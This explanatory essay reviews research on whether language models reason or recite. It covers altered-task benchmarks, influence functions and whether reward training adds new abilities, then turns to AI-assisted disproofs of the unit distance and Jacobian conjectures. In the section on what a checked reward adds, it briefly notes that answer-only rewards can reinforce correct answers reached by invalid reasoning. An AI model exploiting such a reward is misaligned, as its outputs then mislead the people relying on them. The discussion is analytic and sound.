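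The best-known tests of altered tasks date from 2023 to 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun of them on the leading models of 2026. Newer tests of unfamiliar problems, such as interactive puzzles, use different tasks, so they don't show whether the weaknesses found in the earlier tests remain.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on familiar tasks with changed conventions. One task was addition in base 9, where 47 + 35 is 83 because one carries at nine instead of ten. In another, models had to predict what a Python program would do if the language numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. McCoy and colleagues report that the models reliably did worse under the changed conventions. Still, the models often did better than chance, which they could not have done by repeating stored answers to the ordinary versions.

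*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made smaller changes to a popular set of school mathematics problems, turning 100 of them into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. This suggests that some models had learned the original problems too well, perhaps because the problems had leaked into their training data.

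Chance could explain some of the smaller drops. If a model solves 90 of 100 original problems, its score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the score could easily be a few points too high. The new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder.

Adding a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't caused the largest drops in accuracy, up to 65 percentage points, and about 17 for o1-preview. In one problem, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. The models may have learned a shortcut, in the sense used earlier, of assuming that every number in a school problem matters. This is almost always true of such problems, and schoolchildren learn the same shortcut.

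*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, made puzzles larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models trained to reason solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

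The score counted a solution as correct only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended up solved. A model that knows the rule but occasionally slips will therefore seem to collapse. If each move is right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
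| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), raised two other objections. The full list of moves for the largest towers would not fit within the models' output limits. Some test cases in another puzzle, which involves crossing a river in a three-person boat, had no solution, but the models still scored zero for not solving them. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program that solves a tower of 15 discs, but this is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

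*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated the river crossing and Tower of Hanoi tests. Models easily solved large river crossings when the test included only solvable ones. But they still made mistakes on towers of about eight discs even when they could answer in several steps, so output limits do not fully explain the failures.

In the original study by Shojaee's team, a model from Anthropic made up to about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than five in a river crossing puzzle that needs only 11. The team suggested that the web may contain few examples of larger river crossings. They did not count the examples, and the two puzzles also differ in how much planning each move needs.

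In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models learned to transform strings of letters and write out the intermediate steps. They were nearly perfect on the combinations of operations they had trained on but failed almost completely on new combinations. They also failed on strings of a different length from those in training. A little further training on the new kind of problem corrected this.

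Zhao's experiment shows that a model can produce fluent intermediate steps without having learned a general method. But the models had learned only a few operations, and in Li and Webb's experiments a network trained with little variety also failed to separate roles from particular tokens. Large language models train on far more varied text, so it is unclear how far the result applies to them.

Performance on one altered test also doesn't reliably predict performance on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained two families of models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model got 86% on a second and about 50% on a third, which is no better than guessing. When they controlled for performance on the original dataset,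 doing well on one unfamiliar test was sometimes associated with doing well on another and sometimes with doing badly, depending on the model.

### Tracing answers to training documents

All these tests infer from a model's answers what it took from its training data. Influence functions approach the matter from the other side and estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. If a document z had slightly more weight in training, the log probability of the answer would change in proportion to

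I(z) = ∇log p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z),

where H describes how steeply the loss curves around the trained weights. A document has a large positive influence if learning it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. For a large model, researchers can only approximate H.

Berglund and colleagues cite Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023), who used this method on models with up to 52 billion weights. Documents that mentioned A before B influenced whether a model would continue A with B far more than documents with the opposite order did. This suggests that the reversal curse also affects the main stage of training and is not limited to a few invented facts added afterwards.

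Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 40 factual questions with 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. They ranked five million training documents by how much each influenced the answers of two models made by Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights.

For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer, even when it was somewhere in the five million documents. They showed how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula or a piece of code. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers. Influence was also spread more evenly over many documents,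 so no single one mattered very much.

This is what one would expect if the models recalled facts and had learned procedures. It counts against the view that language models answer every question by retrieving a similar one. The evidence is limited because the mathematics was easy, influence functions rely on approximations, and the five million documents were a small sample of the training data, so they may not have included a highly influential one. But the same sample and approximations produced a different pattern for facts, so they are unlikely to explain the contrast.

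The result also helps explain the cipher tests. A model that learns a procedure from many documents should learn it better when more documents show it, even if none of them contains the answer.

### Practice effects in people

People are sensitive to frequency too. They recognise common words faster than rare ones, and someone who has used base 10 since childhood will be slow and unreliable in base 9. This doesn't mean that they can only recite sums. People are better at common tasks because they get more practice at them. They also use probability to fill in what they can't make out, for example when they read bad handwriting or listen in a noisy room.

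Sensitivity to frequency is therefore evidence that a system learned from statistics, as the weak reading of the critics' claim says. A system that could only recite would have zero accuracy when the particular answer was not in its training data. GPT-4 decoded scrambled sentences that nobody had written before, and o1-preview decoded nearly half of the least likely ones, though both did worse than on ordinary sentences.

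The comparison with people works less well for the reversal curse. People recall sequences more easily forwards than backwards, and most say the alphabet more slowly in reverse. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human ordering effect as stark as the one in GPT-3, where learning a fact in one order did not detectably help with the other.

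## Whether reward training adds abilities or strengthens existing ones

Companies now train their leading language models on rewards as well as text, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. Critics have adapted their claim accordingly, arguing that reward training adds no abilities and only increases how often a model gives good answers that its base model already gave occasionally.

### How a reward changes the weights

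Mathematics and programming suit reward training because a program can check the answers, either against a known result or by running the code on test cases. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples a group of answers to each problem, and the checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method called GRPO then compares each answer with its group:

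Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

The weights change in proportion to the sum of Aᵢ ∇log p(answer i), which makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each right answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58.

If all eight answers are wrong, their scores all equal the mean, and the problem has no effect on the weights. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one right answer in eight, but the chance falls to 0.08% if it solves the problem 0.01% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a formal version of this limit, in which no method in this family can make progress if the base model can't produce any correct answer.

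Reward training could extend what a model can solve even if it never introduces token choices that the base model lacked. The review also sets out a stronger argument, that the lack of new token choices makes this impossible. But all problems share the same weights, so rewards for easy problems can make the right answer to a hard one more likely. And the base model may give each token of a solution a reasonable probability, yet almost never produce the whole solution.

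### One attempt or a hundred

To find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers let it try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose that a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Reward training raises its success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero. These are the averages over the two problems:

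| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Someone who reads only the first answer would much prefer the trained model, even though the base model can solve both problems and the trained model only one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the curves of real models cross in this way. They compared base models with reward-trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion weights. They sampled up to 128 or 1,024 answers per problem, depending on the test. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the largest base model led by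 about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The pattern was similar for programming and problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already learned to follow instructions.

Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5 7B through a longer training run and tested it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
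| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

This is good evidence that ordinary reward training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, but the evidence that it also destroys abilities is weaker. When Yue and colleagues compared six training methods, all six raised pass@256 on MATH-500 slightly above the base model's 96.2%, and three matched or slightly exceeded the base model on the held-out competition problems.

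They also argue that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model. For two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's answers a high average probability per token. This shows that the answers were in a familiar style, but it is weaker evidence that the base model would have found them, because a 1,000-token text with an average probability of 0.83 per token has a total probability of about 10⁻⁸¹.

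Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, raised the curve of a Qwen model at every k, so further training doesn't always produce the crossing.

### What reward training selects

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what Qwen's training data contain. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained small models from scratch on mathematical texts and three sets of worked solutions, each with a recognisable format. Two sets used different styles of code, and one used ordinary language. It then rewarded the models for right answers to school mathematics problems.

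A model with 150 million weights that had been trained on all three formats switched almost entirely to one style of code within a single pass through the problems. Its accuracy on single attempts rose most during this switch, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) fell slightly by the end of training. A model with a billion weights, trained on the same mixture, settled on ordinary language.

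The model usually, but not always, converged on the format in which it had been most accurate. In one experiment, the researchers doubled the amount of one format in the original training data. The model then converged on that format even though it had been less accurate in it, and performed worse than a model trained on the smaller amount.

Reward training also improved a model that had seen only one format, so selecting a format wasn't its only effect. Training on school problems raised scores on harder competition problems too. Zhao and colleagues' title describes the switch of format better than it describes these improvements.

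Rewards that carry no information provide much stronger evidence that reward training can work by selection. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only a set of wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

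Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, but they strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 61% of the time when it wrote code and 28% of the time otherwise. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions containing code to about 96%. Making the model start its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

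Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening effect of random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. Without it, increases and decreases in a token's probability should cancel out. Within one batch, clipping stops GRPO from raising a token's probability once it has grown by a certain proportion, often 20%, and from lowering it after a similar fall. A token that starts at 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit of 1.08, because no probability can exceed 1, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72. For such a token, clipping blocks some decreases and no increases, so tokens that were already likely become more likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, though individual runs rose or fell by chance.

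Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that when given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) therefore proposes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains and that strong models from other families can also improve. According to the review, the question is still open.

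The size of the gain is also uncertain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several studies, including this one, understated the models' scores before training, and that reward training should at least improve scores more than a better prompt does. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little from uninformative rewards or got worse. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were newer than any tested model's training data, correct rewards were clearly better, while the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

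*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to find dormant abilities. It trained a version of OLMo 2 on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. Neither the string nor the reward contained any mathematics, so the instruction must have triggered behaviour the model already had.

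A higher score after reward training is therefore not by itself evidence of a new ability. Correct rewards may work differently. In Shao's experiment, they also increased the use of code at first, but the model later used less code as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

### Problems beyond the base model's reach

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reward training, reported that the trained model solved some problems that its base model never had.

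*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this with shorter training. It retested problems that the base model had failed in all of 256 attempts as training went on. A noticeable share became solvable, both among problems like those in training and on a separate test. The base model may have failed some of these problems through bad luck, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The paper analyzes this sampling noise.

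It also gives a reason why pass@256 can fall even while a model learns. The effect on pass@k of a small increase in p is

d(pass@k)/dp = k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is about 198 at p = 0.1% but only 0.0005 at p = 5%. Improving on a problem that the model already solves one time in twenty, as most training does, adds almost nothing to pass@256, while any harm to rarely solved problems lowers it. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on both tests.

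*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But before the reward training, it gave the models a teacher's guidance on the hardest problems. This resembles distillation, so the result is weaker evidence of what reward training can do alone.

### Learning to combine functions

It is hard to know which real mathematics problems were in a base model's training data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a task to avoid this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, which turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". Another reverses the string, so applying both gives "saehit".

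The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B each function separately. The model wrote worked answers while it could see the function definitions, and the researchers then trained it on the correct answers with the definitions removed. In the second stage, they trained it on pairs of functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and rewarded it only when the final string was correct. They then tested it on functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

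| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Text training on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Rewards on pairs | 64% | 27% |

When the model was rewarded on pairs of functions, or on a mixture of pairs and single functions, its accuracy on chains of four was about 15%, though it had never practised chains of three or four. On harder chains, the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts tested. With five functions, the lead of the model trained on the mixture grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly a thousand. On single functions and pairs, where the starting model often succeeded, the trained model's lead shrank as attempts increased, much as Yue and colleagues had observed. Yuan and colleagues argue that a benchmark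 mixing easy and hard problems can hide a new skill in this way.

The kinds of mistakes also changed. Before the reward training, more than half of the answers to three-function problems ignored how the functions were combined, for example by applying only one of them. Afterwards none did, and the most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number problems. After reward training on strings alone, it solved 35%. A model that had not learned the basics did not improve after the string training.

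This counts against the view that reward training only selects among answers the model would have given anyway. It doesn't show that Llama learned the idea of composition from rewards, since it must have read a lot of code with nested functions. The first stage may also have taught it to stop after one function, and the rewards may have partly undone that. The skill also isn't fully general. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, which would match the 64% accuracy on pairs, accuracy on three functions should be 51%, but it was 27%. Some functions lengthen the string, which makes later steps harder and may explain part of the difference.

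In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found similar generalisation when they trained models with rewards on Countdown. The models solved problems with more numbers than in training and used arrangements of operations that they hadn't practised. They mastered calculations that split into two equal halves before they mastered long one-sided chains, and some one-sided forms remained difficult.

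### When composition fails

Other experiments found much less. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with rewards on separate mathematical skills often became good at each, but rarely solved problems that required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the training contained no combined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills wasn't enough for the combined tasks.

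*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan's result. Its models had to chain several calculations in a finite number system, similar to the clock arithmetic described earlier. Reward training on chains of three to five calculations worked only if the model had already seen worked examples with two. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it could do each calculation separately.

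The rarity of right answers may explain the difference. Yuan's model practised on pairs, which it could sometimes solve by luck. At a success rate of 10%, a group of 16 attempts contains a right answer 81% of the time. At 0.01%, the figure is 0.16%, so training has almost no right answers to reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reported this problem with chains of four string functions, where direct reward training stayed below 3% accuracy. Smaller steps helped, as they did with parity. After a short period of training on worked combinations, the model reached about 40%, and rewards then raised this to about 50%.

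Even with such help, the models in these studies seem better at recombining methods than at finding new ones. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. On combinations it hadn't been trained on, such as a moving box with gravity, its score rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. On qualitatively different motion, such as paths that repeat perfectly, it stayed near zero. *OMEGA* likewise found almost no success on most problems that required a new kind of solution. But the base models were small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the much larger reward-trained models that have since produced research mathematics.

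Studies of activity inside models also differ. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward training changes which outputs a model favours but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that rewards mainly amplified existing reasoning-related features, but that 13 features with no measurable role early in training had a clear one by the end. These findings are compatible if training changes some parts of a network and not others.

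### What pass@k can and cannot show

Much of this disagreement depends on treating pass@k as a measure of ability, but a model given many attempts can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Guessing doesn't explain away the result of Yue and colleagues, however, who checked for it by reading the reasoning behind rare successes. Of 25 very hard school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Programming tests are also hard to pass by luck, and the curves crossed there too.

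The more serious difficulty is deciding how small a probability still counts as an ability. A language model gives every text some probability, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually produce a correct answer to any problem. If a solution has a probability of one in a million, it takes about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it, and someone without a way to check answers could not pick it out from the wrong ones. If this counts as an ability of the base model, then reward training adds no abilities by definition.

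*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new solutions by making solvable steps more reliable. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. A complete proof then appears about once in a million attempts, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 0.02%. If training makes each step 95% reliable, complete proofs appear in 36% of attempts. This could be described as only strengthening existing abilities, since the model could already do each step, but it also lets the model solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

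I think this makes the choice between adding and strengthening partly a false one, because the answer depends on whether the base model solved a problem in a realistic number of attempts. Most of the evidence supports the critics on problems it did solve, but the string experiment and the retests of unsolved problems show that rewards can do more than strengthen existing abilities on the rest.

### What a checked reward adds

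Strengthening by reward also differs from the bias amplification described earlier. Suppose a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and makes one particular mistake 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the mistake almost certain, whereas rewarding answers that pass the check makes the right answer more likely. Under the formula p(y) e^(r/β) from the discussion of preference training, with β = 0.2, a reward of 1 for only the right answer raises its probability from 5% to 89%.

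The checker supplies the information that makes this possible. A corpus may contain thousands of programs, but it does not record whether a program the model has just written passes its tests. Running the program provides that information, whereas a coin toss would not, however often it was repeated. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information on average, and less when the outcome is predictable. It carries about 0.29 bits when the model succeeds 5% of the time, and 0.0015 bits when it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

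The claim that a network only repeats correlations in its training text fits reward-trained models less well than base models, because reward-trained models also learn from the results of their own attempts, much as an experimenter learns from the results of her interventions. The weak reading still holds if "training data" includes these results.

The checker adds information only about what it checks. The reward-trained model correctly answered six of the hardest AIME problems in Yue's sample, but for two of them, none of the attempts that reached the right answer used valid reasoning. A reward based on the final answer would have reinforced those attempts too.

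## Results that the training data did not contain

The string functions in Yuan's experiment were new to the model only because the researchers had just invented them. In 2026, AI companies began to report answers to questions that mathematicians and biologists had been unable to settle. A model can't have copied an answer that nobody had written down, but it may have assembled the answer from things people had written. Most of the argument about these results is over how much that diminishes them.

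### Grades of novelty

A result can be new to different degrees:

- New wording expresses something known in a sentence that nobody has written before.
- A new combination of known methods answers a question that none of them had answered alone.
- A new method gives other people a concept or technique that they can use on further problems.

Language models routinely produce new wording, which is consistent with describing them as parrots that stitch sequences together. That description fits less well when a model successfully combines methods in a proof, because a proof fails if any step does not follow from the ones before it.

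Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a test made entirely of unsolved mathematical problems. Epoch AI explains this choice by describing a spectrum that runs from contamination, where the training data already contained the solution, to recombinations of known results that can amount to real research. It adds that it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls on this spectrum.

Several kinds of evidence help, and each leaves a gap:

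| Evidence | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists regarded the problem as open | Copying a well-known solution | An overlooked or unpublished solution |
| The training data end before the solution appeared | Copying the published solution | Drafts and private data that circulated earlier |
| A search of the literature finds nothing | Copying from an obscure paper | The same idea in another field's vocabulary |
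| Experts review the result | Errors, and old ideas in disguise | Whether the model found an idea or had read it |

In June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* reported no example of a language model turning its training data into a conceptual discovery like August Kekulé's realisation that benzene molecules are rings. Such a discovery would be close to a new method, whereas the best-documented result since then is a new combination.

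### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart if you place n points on a flat surface. With four points, a square with sides of length 1 gives four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles of the same side length, joined along one side, give five.

For large n, Erdős used a square grid. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, so he looked for a distance that occurs in many directions. From any point of a large grid, there are 8 others at a distance of √5, 16 at √65 and 32 at √1105. These numbers are 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17, and every further prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of directions. Shrinking the grid then turns the chosen distance into 1. But the primes keep getting larger, and the grid has to grow with them. The number of pairs is therefore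 only about

n^(1 + c/log log n),

where c is a constant. The exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows, though extremely slowly.

Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed ε > 0, every large enough set of n points in the plane has fewer than n^(1+ε) unit distances (pairs of points exactly 1 apart). The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3), so he could have been wrong. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances.

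Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In this version, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so a set would need around 10 to the power of 5 × 10³⁶ points before the factor n^ε reached 2. The conjecture is still false, because it requires the exponent to fall below every fixed number greater than 1.

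### How the construction works

A point of the grid with coordinates a and b can be written as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with larger number systems, called number fields, in which each number has several versions. In a system that contains √2, for example, 3 + √2 has a second version, 3 − √2, because both square roots of 2 obey the same algebra. Suppose that each number has f versions in this sense, each of them a point in the plane. The simplified proof then goes as follows:

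1. Choose a system in which a number whose distance from zero is 1 in one version has this distance in all of them.
2. Collect the numbers, with a fixed denominator, whose f versions all lie within a fixed radius. Draw each as a point in the plane, using only one version.
3. Find many numbers u at distance 1 from zero. Whenever x and x + u are both in the collection, their points are exactly 1 apart.
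4. Let f grow while the radius and the denominator stay the same.

The collection has at most Bᶠ points, and the number of unit distances, counted from both ends, is at least Aᶠ. Neither A nor B depends on f. If A is larger than B, the number of pairs grows at least like the number of points raised to the power

log A / log B,

which stays above 1 however large f becomes. With A = 11 and B = 10, it would be about 1.04.

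The hard part is finding enough numbers u. A suitable prime splits into many factors in the larger system, and the number of ways to combine these factors grows exponentially with f. These combinations fall into classes. If there are far more combinations than classes, some class must contain many combinations, and dividing these by one another leads to numbers at distance 1 from zero. This requires that the prime keep splitting as the systems grow and that the number of classes not grow too fast. Number theorists already knew of an infinite sequence of systems with both properties, called a class field tower.

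According to Arul Shankar, one of the nine, Erdős's construction used more and more primes in a fixed number system, whereas the model's construction kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems.

### How original the proof is

Nearly every part of the proof has a precedent in earlier work. Alon and colleagues trace the sorting argument to Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, the towers to Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, and the control over splitting primes to Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Other mathematicians had used such towers to construct codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. The new idea was to let the size of the number system grow without limit in a problem about points in the plane.

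Will Sawin explains why people had missed the counterexample. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and enlarge the radius, but this gives Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks. Someone who tried it would see no reason to go on to a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked briefly for a counterexample using a changing family of systems of limited size, without success. He had thought of increasing the size, but considered it a frightening approach that often fails. He also warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

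Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation. He thinks a person would have needed an unlikely combination of circumstances to find it: serious time to spend on the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith that other number systems would help, and enough knowledge of class field theory. Shankar goes further and credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". He says most of the model's recorded reasoning went into constructing a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture.

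Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. But he was relieved that it gave a counterexample to the conjecture, because he could more easily imagine a program finding one by trying many things than supplying the major new idea that a proof of the conjecture seemed to need.

He also proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the approximate length in bits, k, of the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, which is about a thousand for ten bits and a trillion for forty. For the unit distance problem, Gowers thinks a few fairly generic hints would have brought an expert much closer to the proof, such as to look for a counterexample and, later, to try number systems of increasing size. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution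 of a related Erdős problem would have taken many more bits.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the nine to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying this one, but nobody had a reason to assemble them. She also points out that the model's paper does not properly cite the earlier work. Missing citations would suggest that a human author had come up with the ideas independently, but they are not evidence of this for a language model, which is "familiar" with the earlier work in some sense. Victor Wang adds that, judging by its recorded reasoning, the model probably used the papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

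*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system, in which many agents, all running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, later worked on the problem in 15 rounds without internet access and produced a 22-page draft with the same central design. The system's developers ran it after the answer was known, and a draft is weaker evidence than a checked proof. Still, if two models from different companies arrive at the same construction, it is probably fairly easy to reach from the published literature, as Gowers's estimate would suggest.

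### A counterexample with an unclear history

The Jacobian conjecture was disproved two months later, and the result is much easier to verify than to attribute. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be reversed in a small area around any point. The conjecture, open since 1939, was that the map can then be reversed everywhere by another polynomial map.

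*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) prints the counterexample for n = 3:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check these three points by hand. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples for every larger n.

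Within weeks, mathematicians had explained and extended the example. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, describes it geometrically as a map that sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve, and generalises this idea. van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, gives another way to find such a map. By November, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) treated the conjecture as disproved in dimensions three and above. It is still open in dimension two.

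Gao credits the original counterexample to Levent Alpöge, who announced it on 19 July. Gao says that he had the main idea for the later generalisation and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing. The mathematics is solid, but the example is weak evidence about neural networks because we can't tell from the formulas or the checks how much a language model contributed to the original discovery.

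### Successes and attempts

Famous results are a selected sample, so estimating how often models succeed requires fixing the problems and the budget in advance and counting the failures too. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced such a test on 1 September, with 68 conjectures that were open in August. Bloom chose them so that a solution to any one would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

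The problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can run programs and consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but it has no internet access or human help. A separate program accepts a submission only if it proves or disproves exactly the stated conjecture.

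By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) had solutions, according to Epoch AI. The count includes solutions from outside Epoch, with or without AI, and from extra attempts with larger budgets, so 25% is not any one model's success rate. If the list is complete, it is the upper limit on any model's official score up to that date. No model Epoch had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, and none of the solutions existed at that point, so the models can't have achieved their official successes by repeating published proofs.

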